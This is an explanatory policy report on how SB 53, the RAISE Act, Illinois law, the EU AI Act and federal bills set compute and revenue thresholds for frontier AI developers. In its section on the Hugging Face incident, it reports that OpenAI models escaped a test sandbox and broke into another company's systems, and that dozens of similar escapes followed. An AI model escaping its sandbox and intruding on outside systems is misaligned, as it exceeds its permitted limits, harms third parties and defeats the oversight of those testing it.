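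Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were reportedly trained with less than 10^26 operations, in many cases "considerably less". *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish clarified that the count includes post-training and reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026). The clarification matters because a company could truthfully report a small pre-training total while using far more compute on reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts both stages, so most of the year's Claude models are probably not frontier models under the law.

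Anthropic did not give totals for individual models or say which were above or below the line. The exceptions may well be its strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of leading models, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 operations for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, are below the line.

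The statement also leaves out unreleased models, although a developer's status under SB 53 depends on any model it has trained or begun to train, and Anthropic has stronger models that it has not released. It is also unclear from the statement how Anthropic treated distillation. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from Mythos 5, a larger model. If so, a low compute total for Opus 4.8 would leave out compute that contributed to its abilities, though SB 53 as written probably leaves it out too.

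David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has put leading models at about 10^27 operations, at least ten times the total for most of this year's Claude models. The two statements can both be true, since Sacks may have had the very largest models in mind and other companies may use more compute to get similar results. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their data. Still, 10^27 operations can't be the usual amount of compute needed to reach the frontier if Anthropic has reached it several times with a tenth of that or less.

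### What the law still requires of Anthropic

The law still covers Anthropic even though most of its models are small. At its present revenue, the company remains a large frontier developer with all the company-wide duties, regardless of what it trains next.

The duties tied to particular models, however, apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic trained a Claude model with 8 × 10^25 operations, the law would not require a release report, incident reports or quarterly summaries about it, even if no company had a better model at its release. Anthropic could publish the information voluntarily, as AI companies did before SB 53, but the law was meant to end the reliance on voluntary disclosure.

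A new company that matched Anthropic's methods and kept every model below the line could sell models as capable as ones that led the field in 2026 and have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. No such company is known to exist, and developing methods that good may require experiments large enough to cross the line.

The legislature's finding that another law may be needed, in the text reproduced as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), concerns smaller companies and models behind the frontier. That doesn't describe Anthropic, which is not small and some of whose models below the line were at the frontier when it released them. The working group's warning about better algorithms came closer to predicting this gap. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would be unsurprising for a threshold chosen in 2023 to miss such models.

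Kaplan still calls training compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the disclosure does not show that it has stopped mattering. IT之家 reports that McCandlish concluded regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has favoured a lower line, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

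### How far off the outside estimates were

Developers rarely publish their training compute totals, so outsiders have to infer whether a model crosses the 10^26 line. Nesov's estimates for the Opus 4 models are a good example because he explained his earlier assumptions and how the disclosure changed them.

The calculation uses the shortcut formula for training compute. It needs a number of active parameters, which Nesov chose partly to fit Anthropic's likely profit margin on running the model. It also needs a number of training tokens, which he took to be a fixed multiple of the parameters, on the assumption that Anthropic had balanced the two efficiently. He had been working with about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each:

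6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

He now suggests about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Fairly small changes to two assumptions have cut the estimate from three times SB 53's threshold to about three-quarters of it. A smaller model also gets less training data, so reducing the model's size by about 30% roughly halves the estimate. Halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

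To justify the smaller size, Nesov had to lower his assumption about how fully Anthropic uses its chips when it runs the model, from 60% to 70% down to perhaps 40%. If Anthropic gets less work from each chip, the model has to be smaller to fit its costs. He had also assumed that the model was trained with 8-bit numbers, and now thinks 16-bit is more likely. On most chips before Nvidia's new Rubin generation, 8-bit calculations run about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. SB 53 counts operations the same way at any precision, so someone who knew exactly how many chips a company had used and for how long, but not the number format, could still get the operation count wrong by a factor of two.

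This is a poor result on the working group's test of external verifiability. A well-informed outsider had put several models on the wrong side of the line, as far as he can now tell, and he learned of the error only from the developer's announcement. An official working from public information would have done no better. Counts of models above 10^26 that rest on similar estimates have the same weakness, and the announcement gives reason to expect that some of those counts are too high.

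Nesov does not think compute has become useless for finding dangerous models. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods found since then give about three times as much capability for the same compute. A developer with those methods would then need

(3 × 10^26) / 3 = 10^26 operations

to build another Fable 5.0, and more than that to match Fable 5.2. Both inputs are guesses. If they are right, SB 53's line would now fall almost exactly at the level of one of the strongest models of 2026, which is where a frontier law might want it, but the next improvement in training would put that level below the line.

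### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state, and published explanations of why differ. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 compute line alone.

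The other accounts point to the law's definition of a reportable incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the break-in did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase most naturally refers to the seriousness of the incident, not the number of training operations.

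A developer must report an incident only if the model is a frontier model and the incident is of a kind the law lists. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. If it had trained each of them with 10^27 operations, they would have met the first condition, but on KQED's account the incident would still have failed the second. If the models were below 10^26, OpenAI would have had two separate reasons not to report. McCandlish's reported explanation could therefore be part of the reason there was no report, but a lower compute line would not by itself have led to one.

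The proposals that followed fit this reading. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), the request concerned conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. In November, after dozens of similar escapes, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced state recommendations that include wider incident reporting.

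### Open-weight models

Models that anyone can download are the hardest test of the compute line, because their developers can't withdraw them and the best are close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate how far these models were behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

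Earlier Chinese models give an idea of the compute involved. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the same method. Both models were at roughly a thirtieth of SB 53's line. To reach it, Moonshot would have had to make the active part of Kimi K2 ten times larger and more than triple its training data.

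Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much stronger model, and Moonshot may have used far more compute to train it. But if Anthropic could reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, a company three months behind may not have needed more. The comparison is uncertain because Anthropic considers itself unusually efficient, and a less efficient developer would need more compute for the same result. Judging by other models, Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably below the line.

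SB 53's definitions don't exempt developers that publish their models' parameters or are based abroad. If Moonshot or DeepSeek trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would meet the definition of a frontier developer, though California would find it hard to enforce the law against a company whose staff and computers are in China. DeepSeek also earned so little in 2025 that in 2026 it would have had at most the basic duties, without the threat of civil penalties. Amazon's revenue is too high for this protection, so its status depends only on whether Ergo or another of its models has passed the compute line.

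Distributing a model does not make a company a frontier developer under the law either. A cloud company in San Francisco that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and sells access to it would not qualify, because it has not trained anything.

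## How do New York, Illinois, the EU and federal bills draw the line?

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The New York bill included a rule for small models trained using large ones. In 2026 New York dropped that rule and copied SB 53's definitions, and Illinois then copied them. The European Union uses a lower compute threshold and lets officials reclassify individual models. The federal bill with the most detailed definitions measures companies partly by what they spend on AI.

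### New York's first definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, counted a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. California's vetoed SB 1047 had used the same test. The RAISE Act also covered any model distilled from one that met this test, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier Senate print had no $5 million minimum, so a distilled model could have counted however little its compute cost.

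Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations gives an idea of how far down the distillation rule reached:

($5 million / $70 million) × 10^26 ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fourteenth of the general compute threshold. At the same price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so for ordinary models the cost condition would have been stricter than the compute condition.

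The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This wording would have left out weak models trained on a strong model's output. But someone would have had to decide how similar the two models were, and outsiders often would not have known which model's output the developer had used.

The duties fell on "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company with a model that passed the double test had already spent that much, so the total mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled from other people's. A company that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have had to train 17 of them before the bill covered it. The distillation rule would therefore have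 applied mostly to the smaller models of the largest labs.

SB 53 now misses those models. If Nesov is right that Anthropic partly distilled Claude Opus 4.8 from Mythos 5, New York's original definition could have covered Opus 4.8 even if Anthropic trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations. Mythos 5 would also have had to pass the double test.

The bill also made the buyer the large developer if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model. SB 53 has no such rule and defines a frontier developer by who did the training.

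### The amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

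The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) took up in January, replaces the original definitions with SB 53's, which set thresholds of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few New York qualifiers. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

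Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the amendment narrows the class of large developers by replacing a compute test with a revenue test. For example, a lab that spent $150 million on a training run and earned $50 million last year moves from the full set of duties to the basic one. Other changes widen the law's coverage. The amendment drops the cost condition, so a model just above 10^26 operations counts even if training it cost only $75 million. It also counts compute used for later fine-tuning, and it makes a company a frontier developer when the training run starts.

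Dropping the distillation rule is harder to justify, because a revenue threshold doesn't replace it. Hochul's complaint about specificity may explain the change, since the rule's phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" is vaguer than anything in SB 53. The legislature could have made the phrase more precise by naming, for instance, a benchmark and a permitted gap between the two models' scores.

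A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the law, and from 2028 it will recommend changes every year. The rulemaking clause does not mention the thresholds, so the office probably cannot change the 10^26 or $500 million figures. It might be able to decide how to count, such as whether synthetic data belongs in the total. The office will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement with it, so outsiders can see which developers accept that the law covers them. Under SB 53, outsiders have to infer this from published frameworks.

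### Illinois

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer as SB 53 does. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the same compute and revenue thresholds for the signed version.

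The texts differ in small ways. SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that stops training them stays covered. The Illinois definition covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" one, so a company that has stopped could argue that it is no longer covered. The Illinois definitions have no exemption for universities. The Illinois text also encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving models below the compute line, such as one trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

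As Crowell & Moring point out, the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, wherever the developer is based, which in effect means every major one.

Because New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, a company can count its computing operations and revenue once for all three states. But the two states also copied the gaps in SB 53. If most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are not frontier models in California, they are not frontier models in New York or Illinois either. If New York had kept its cost test and distillation rule, legislators could soon have compared the results of two different definitions.

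### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act, which the working group held up as an example of flexibility, starts with capability. Its upper tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

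The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines expect developers to estimate the total before a large training run starts, so they can tell whether the rule applies as early as they can under SB 53. The guidelines also set a second, much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model usually qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Developers of models that meet only this lower threshold have lighter duties.

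An EU developer whose model is above 10^25 operations can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by submitting arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" does not present such risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission accepts or rejects those arguments. For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations scores well below the leaders, its developer could use that result to argue for release from the upper tier. California's law makes no exception for poor results once a model is above its threshold.

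That argument gets easier to make as the frontier advances, because the definition compares each model with the best ones. Such a definition suits a law meant to track the leaders more than it suits one aimed at specific dangers, since those dangers do not shrink when stronger models appear.

The Commission can also bring in a model below 10^25. It may designate one on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. In deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the tier, the Commission has to consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

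- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset, measured for example in tokens
- the training compute, or related estimates of cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
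- the number of registered end-users

Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption about a model's market reach, which is only one of the seven criteria. The Commission must still decide whether the model belongs in the tier, so the figure is not a second threshold. A popular but weak model could have 50,000 business customers and stay out.

The EU's list draws on three of the working group's four families: resources, evaluated capability and impact. It does not include company size. Developers with similar models are treated the same whether their revenue is zero or $100 billion, so low revenue does not exempt a lab from the EU's duties as it does from most of SB 53's.

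The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 so far. One reason is probably that the threshold is low enough to cover most models near the frontier already. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier model under any of the three state laws, but its training compute would be five times the EU threshold. Designation would matter more for models like Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone can download and which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Until the Commission designates such a model, it will be unclear how much evidence the Commission requires or how long a decision takes.

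Once a model has been designated for six months, its developer can ask the Commission to reassess it if the developer has new reasons. The Commission can also amend the thresholds, and add benchmarks and indicators, through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. This comes close to what Bommasani and colleagues recommended, since the Commission can change what is measured as well as the threshold.

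### Modified models in the EU

SB 53's test for a company that modifies a model is whether that company has itself used more than 10^26 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that changes someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the change took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is in the systemic-risk tier, so is the modified model. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

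Consider again the company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and the unrelated company that improves it with another 5 × 10^25. Neither is a frontier developer under SB 53. In the EU, the original is already above 10^25, and the improvement is well over a third of it:

(5 × 10^25) / (8 × 10^25) = 62.5%

Both companies are then providers of systemic-risk models. The firm that uses 10^22 operations to adapt a large model still has none of those duties in either place.

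The proportional rule can miss dangerous changes to a model. Removing its safeguards may take far less than a third of the compute used in the original training, yet it can increase the danger more than lengthy further training in French or accounting.

### Federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed size test of these measures. Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced it in July with Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and others. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The bill keeps the compute threshold, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives as 10^26 operations, but replaces SB 53's single revenue figure with two conditions, both of which a developer must meet.

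A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large frontier developer" had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. The spending total includes money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. The test applies anew on the first day of every month.

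Spread evenly, $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year, around a thirtieth of SB 53's line. This and the monthly calculation remove much of the delay that makes annual revenue a poor test for fast-growing labs. DeepSeek took in roughly $78 million between January 2025 and July 2026, so it would have passed the bill's revenue condition by 1 August 2026, whereas it may still be below SB 53's revenue line in 2027. (DeepSeek would also need a model above 10^26 operations and enough development spending.)

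The spending condition does what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted a company-based trigger to do, but the bill weakens it by also requiring revenue. A lab that has spent $5 billion on research but has no product is not a large frontier developer, because it has no revenue.

The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years. The bill also requires each threshold to be set so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which usually call for a lower compute threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded that the compute threshold should now be 3 × 10^25, they could say so in the published review but could not make the change.

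Heim and Koessler gave good reasons for sometimes raising a threshold, so the power to do so has some use. It protects small developers if the threshold becomes too low, but the bill doesn't similarly protect the public if the threshold becomes too high.

These figures come from the July text. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally on the new version. Two newer proposals compete with it: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The paper compares the three proposals by what the government could do to a covered model and gives no compute or revenue threshold for any.

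The choice of line would matter more in the two newer proposals than in the state laws. Under the MONITOR Act, a covered developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a start-up covered by mistake could have nothing to sell until the regulator acted. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and they could eventually supply the capability tests required for a better threshold. The law would still need a simpler measure to determine which companies receive evaluators. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that another draft, which David Sacks attributes to Anthropic, would put the line at 10^25.

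### One developer under each rule

| Rule | Metric | Value | Who decides | Way in for a developer below the line | Way out for one above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2025 text | Training compute and its market cost, plus total spending on frontier models | 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus $100 million in total | Developer applies figures set by the legislature | Distilled models costing over $5 million can count towards the total | Academic research only |
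| New York, as amended | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 operations, then $500 million a year | Developer applies figures set by the legislature | None | Academic research and Empire AI |
| Illinois | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 operations, then $500 million a year | Developer applies figures set by the legislature | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Capability, presumed from training compute | 10^25 operations | Developer notifies, and the Commission rules on rebuttals and designations | Designation under Annex XIII | Rebuttal, or reassessment after designation |
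| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Training compute, then revenue and AI spending over 36 months | 10^26 operations, then $50 million and $1 billion (top tier: $5 billion and $10 billion) | Developer applies figures that an official may raise | None | None for a single developer, though a higher threshold would release several |

Suppose a lab sells its models in New York, Chicago and Paris. Training its flagship model took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $140 million in compute. The lab then distilled a smaller model with nearly the same abilities, using 8 × 10^24 operations at a cost of $5.6 million. Last year the lab earned $300 million. Over the past three years it earned $450 million and spent $2 billion developing AI.

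New York's June 2025 text would have covered both models and treated the lab as a large developer. Under New York's amended law and the Illinois law, only the flagship is a frontier model, and the lab falls into the lower tier because its revenue was below $500 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also cover only the flagship, but the lab would be a large frontier developer because it met both the revenue and spending conditions.

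In the EU, the flagship's training compute is twenty times the threshold, and the lab's revenue is irrelevant. The smaller model's own training run is below the threshold, but the AI Act's recital also counts compute used to generate synthetic data. If the flagship used 3 × 10^24 operations to write the smaller model's training text, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. If it used only 10^24, the total stays below the threshold, though the Commission could still designate the model.

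Now suppose the lab had used better methods and reached the same performance with 6 × 10^25 operations, never training anything larger. Its revenue, spending and customers are unchanged. Neither state law covers the lab, and neither would the July FRONTIER Act or New York's original text, whose distillation rule needed a parent model above 10^26. The EU still presumes that the model belongs in its upper tier. If better methods cut the compute by another factor of ten, to 6 × 10^24 operations, that presumption would no longer apply. The model's capabilities would still meet the EU's definition, but unless the lab came forward, the Commission or its scientific panel would have to notice the model.

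## Who can change California's thresholds, and should the compute line be lowered?

Only the Legislature can amend SB 53's definitions, including the compute threshold. No California official can change the threshold, or bring a model below it into coverage as the European Commission can. The law does require the state's Department of Technology to send the Legislature recommended changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

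### What the department has to weigh

Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires the California Department of Technology to advise on "whether and how" to update three definitions, so that "frontier model" and "frontier developer" reflect the actual frontier and "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced companies. The department can therefore propose a different measure as well as a different number. It has no such mandate over the law's duties or its list of reportable incidents, so its review won't settle whether developers must report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

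The section also lists the factors the department must consider, three of which match the practical tests in the working group's report.

| Factor in section 22757.14 | Working group's test | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person can know before training or deployment that the law will apply | Determination time | Planned compute, last year's revenue |
| How complex it is to decide who is covered | Measurability | One quantity with clear counting rules |
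| Whether parties other than the developer can check | External verifiability | Audited revenue, or compute on rented chips |
| Thresholds in international standards or federal rules | None | Whatever Congress adopts |
| Views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies | None | Depends on who responds |

The statute does not quite match Bommasani and colleagues on measurability, because they also cared whether people agree on how to measure a quantity, while the statute calls only for simpler determinations. The three factors favor compute and revenue over capability tests, however well those tests track danger. Arnold and Bernardo had wanted the working group to consider how closely a measure follows risk and how easily a company can evade it. Neither is on the department's list, but the department could consider both under the section's opening words, which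 call for definitions that reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

The aims can also conflict. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models, including ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26 operations, and it expected other major labs to cross that threshold soon. Since then, Anthropic has disclosed that it reached the frontier several times without crossing the threshold, so the definition of a frontier model no longer meets its aim. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help, but it would also classify some companies well behind the leaders as "frontier developers", contrary to the aim of that definition. The department could avoid the conflict by recommending a lower threshold for large companies only.

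If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Congress has not passed such a law. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would point the department to a threshold of 10^26, and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would point it to 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 has less formal weight, because SB 53 refers to international standards and the AI Act is the law of one jurisdiction. The list does not mention other states, although New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, which would no longer match if California changed its own.

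The libertarian Reason Foundation argues for aligning state definitions in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which warns of a patchwork if five or ten more states write their own. Its example is Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has no compute line and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

### The 2026 call for comments

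The department collected comments through an online form and said it would review only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. It reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name, and told people not to include confidential information. That rule is reasonable for a public consultation, but it discouraged companies from supplying the most useful evidence, which is how much compute they used to train each model. Without those figures, the department can't tell which models a given compute threshold would cover.

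The deadline also came before Anthropic proposed 10^25, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and before Anthropic's December disclosure. The department can still consider these events, because the statute requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments". The department had filed no recommendations by August 2026, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature.

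### From recommendation to law

The Legislature can ignore the department's advice, and the Reason Foundation treats it as an open question whether the department can persuade lawmakers. Even a willing Legislature takes time. California bills usually take effect the following January, as Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out. A recommendation that arrives on 1 January 2027 would ordinarily become law on 1 January 2028, nineteen months after comments closed. If algorithms improve as fast as Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall over those months by a factor of

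6^(19/12) ≈ 17

The factor would be about 3 at twofold a year, the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Either way, a threshold chosen to fit mid-2026 evidence would be too high when it took effect.

A bill with an urgency clause would take effect at once, but it needs two-thirds of each house. A popular bill could reach that threshold, as SB 53 narrowly did with 57 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 29 in the 40-seat Senate. Any change would also go to a new governor, because Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

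### Other ways to keep a threshold current

Changing the threshold by statute makes elected legislators accountable for the decision, gives companies a figure that stays fixed for at least a year, and lets the Legislature adjust the duties in the same bill. But it also opens the law's other compromises to renegotiation. The September 2025 amendments imposed basic duties on low-revenue labs but also removed the independent audits.

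A legislature can instead let an agency change the figure by regulation. Drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General this power until September 2025, and California Assembly staff said it would help the bill keep up with advances in technology. An agency can act between legislative sessions and employ people who understand training runs. The objection is that one official could impose duties on a whole class of companies without a legislative vote.

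Limits on the power to change thresholds answer much of this objection. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would put procedural, judicial and structural safeguards on an agency's power to make rules. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them, and in the EU either the Parliament or the Council can block a change. California could let the department choose any compute threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and give the Legislature 60 days to reject its choice. Small companies would then know the lowest threshold they could face. But if dangerous models came to need only 3 × 10^24 operations, the department could not lower the threshold far enough to cover them.

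Automatic indexing removes the official altogether. It works well for money, and Anthropic's framework would adjust its $500 million revenue line for inflation, which SB 53 does not do. An index for compute needs a rate of algorithmic progress, and the published estimates are far apart. The Reason Foundation uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, slower than any of the rates discussed earlier. Suppose a statute had set the line at 10^26 on 1 January 2026 and then lowered it at a fixed rate:

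| Rate of efficiency gain in the statute | Line on 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Twofold a year | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold a year | 7.7 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 160. The lowest is below the 10^23 operations that the EU uses only to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A legislature that wanted the line to track the leading developers could instead index it upward, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. At recent growth rates, that line would rise about fivefold a year, but officials would have to know how much compute the largest run used, which its developer probably keeps secret.

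A law that named the companies it covers would not need to count training operations. SB 53 covers so few companies that the list would be short, and Anthropic would be on it however efficiently it trained its models. Brookings reports that some observers fear a "regulatory cliff" that gives companies a reason to stay just below 10^26 operations or to arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold, and a list would remove that reason.

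A list of named companies would omit a new lab until someone noticed it, and DeepSeek shows how quickly an obscure company can become important. Whoever keeps the list could also use it to punish a critic or protect a friend. A statute that named companies might face a challenge under California's constitution, which disfavours special laws where a general one would do. An agency could instead designate companies under published criteria, with a right of appeal, but choosing those criteria would raise the same questions as choosing a threshold. Designation probably works best as an addition to a numerical threshold, to cover the few companies that the threshold misses.

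### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's framework pairs its 10^25 compute threshold with a size test ($500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending). The company bases the compute figure on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It says this amount may fall, and a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. More Claude models would probably come under the rules, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish considers reasonable, according to IT之家. Anthropic expects the proposal to affect it more than most of its rivals, which counts in the proposal's favour, although Anthropic can pay for compliance more easily than a smaller competitor.

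The framework became controversial when Politico published a draft federal bill in October. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

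David Sacks attacked the compute line the next day. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St., he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises an argument about competition that he added on 30 November. He argued that the line is about a hundredth of the compute he associates with leading models, so it would cover developers of less capable systems, and that well-funded labs can absorb the cost of complying but their smaller rivals may not be able to.

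Sacks is right that a compute line of 10^25 would not by itself exempt start-ups. Many of them can raise the roughly $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 for a training run of that size, and computing has become cheaper since. His comparison with the leaders is less convincing, because Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models trained on less than ten times as much compute as the proposed line.

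The reply to Sacks is that a company-size test would exempt the start-ups. The June framework does exempt them, since a developer with modest sales and a modest research budget has no obligations under it, even if training its model took 9 × 10^25 operations.

It is less true of the draft bill. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a version last edited on 29 September, with two tiers of developer and a $500 million revenue test. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained or started training one is a frontier developer, regardless of size. By Rijo's summary, the biggest labs would bear the costly duties, such as publishing safety plans and paying outside experts to evaluate their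 models every 180 days. The bill would cover a start-up above 10^25, as Sacks says, but the revenue test should exempt it from the most expensive duties.

The treatment of fine-tuning could matter more to start-ups than the exponent in the compute threshold. SB 53 applies its threshold to the compute a company has itself used or intends to use. Rijo's account of the draft includes no such condition. If the bill lacks one, a start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with little compute might count as having trained a frontier model. Because a great many companies adapt models this way, "most of Silicon Valley" would then be less of an exaggeration. Copying SB 53's condition into the bill would solve the problem without changing the compute threshold.

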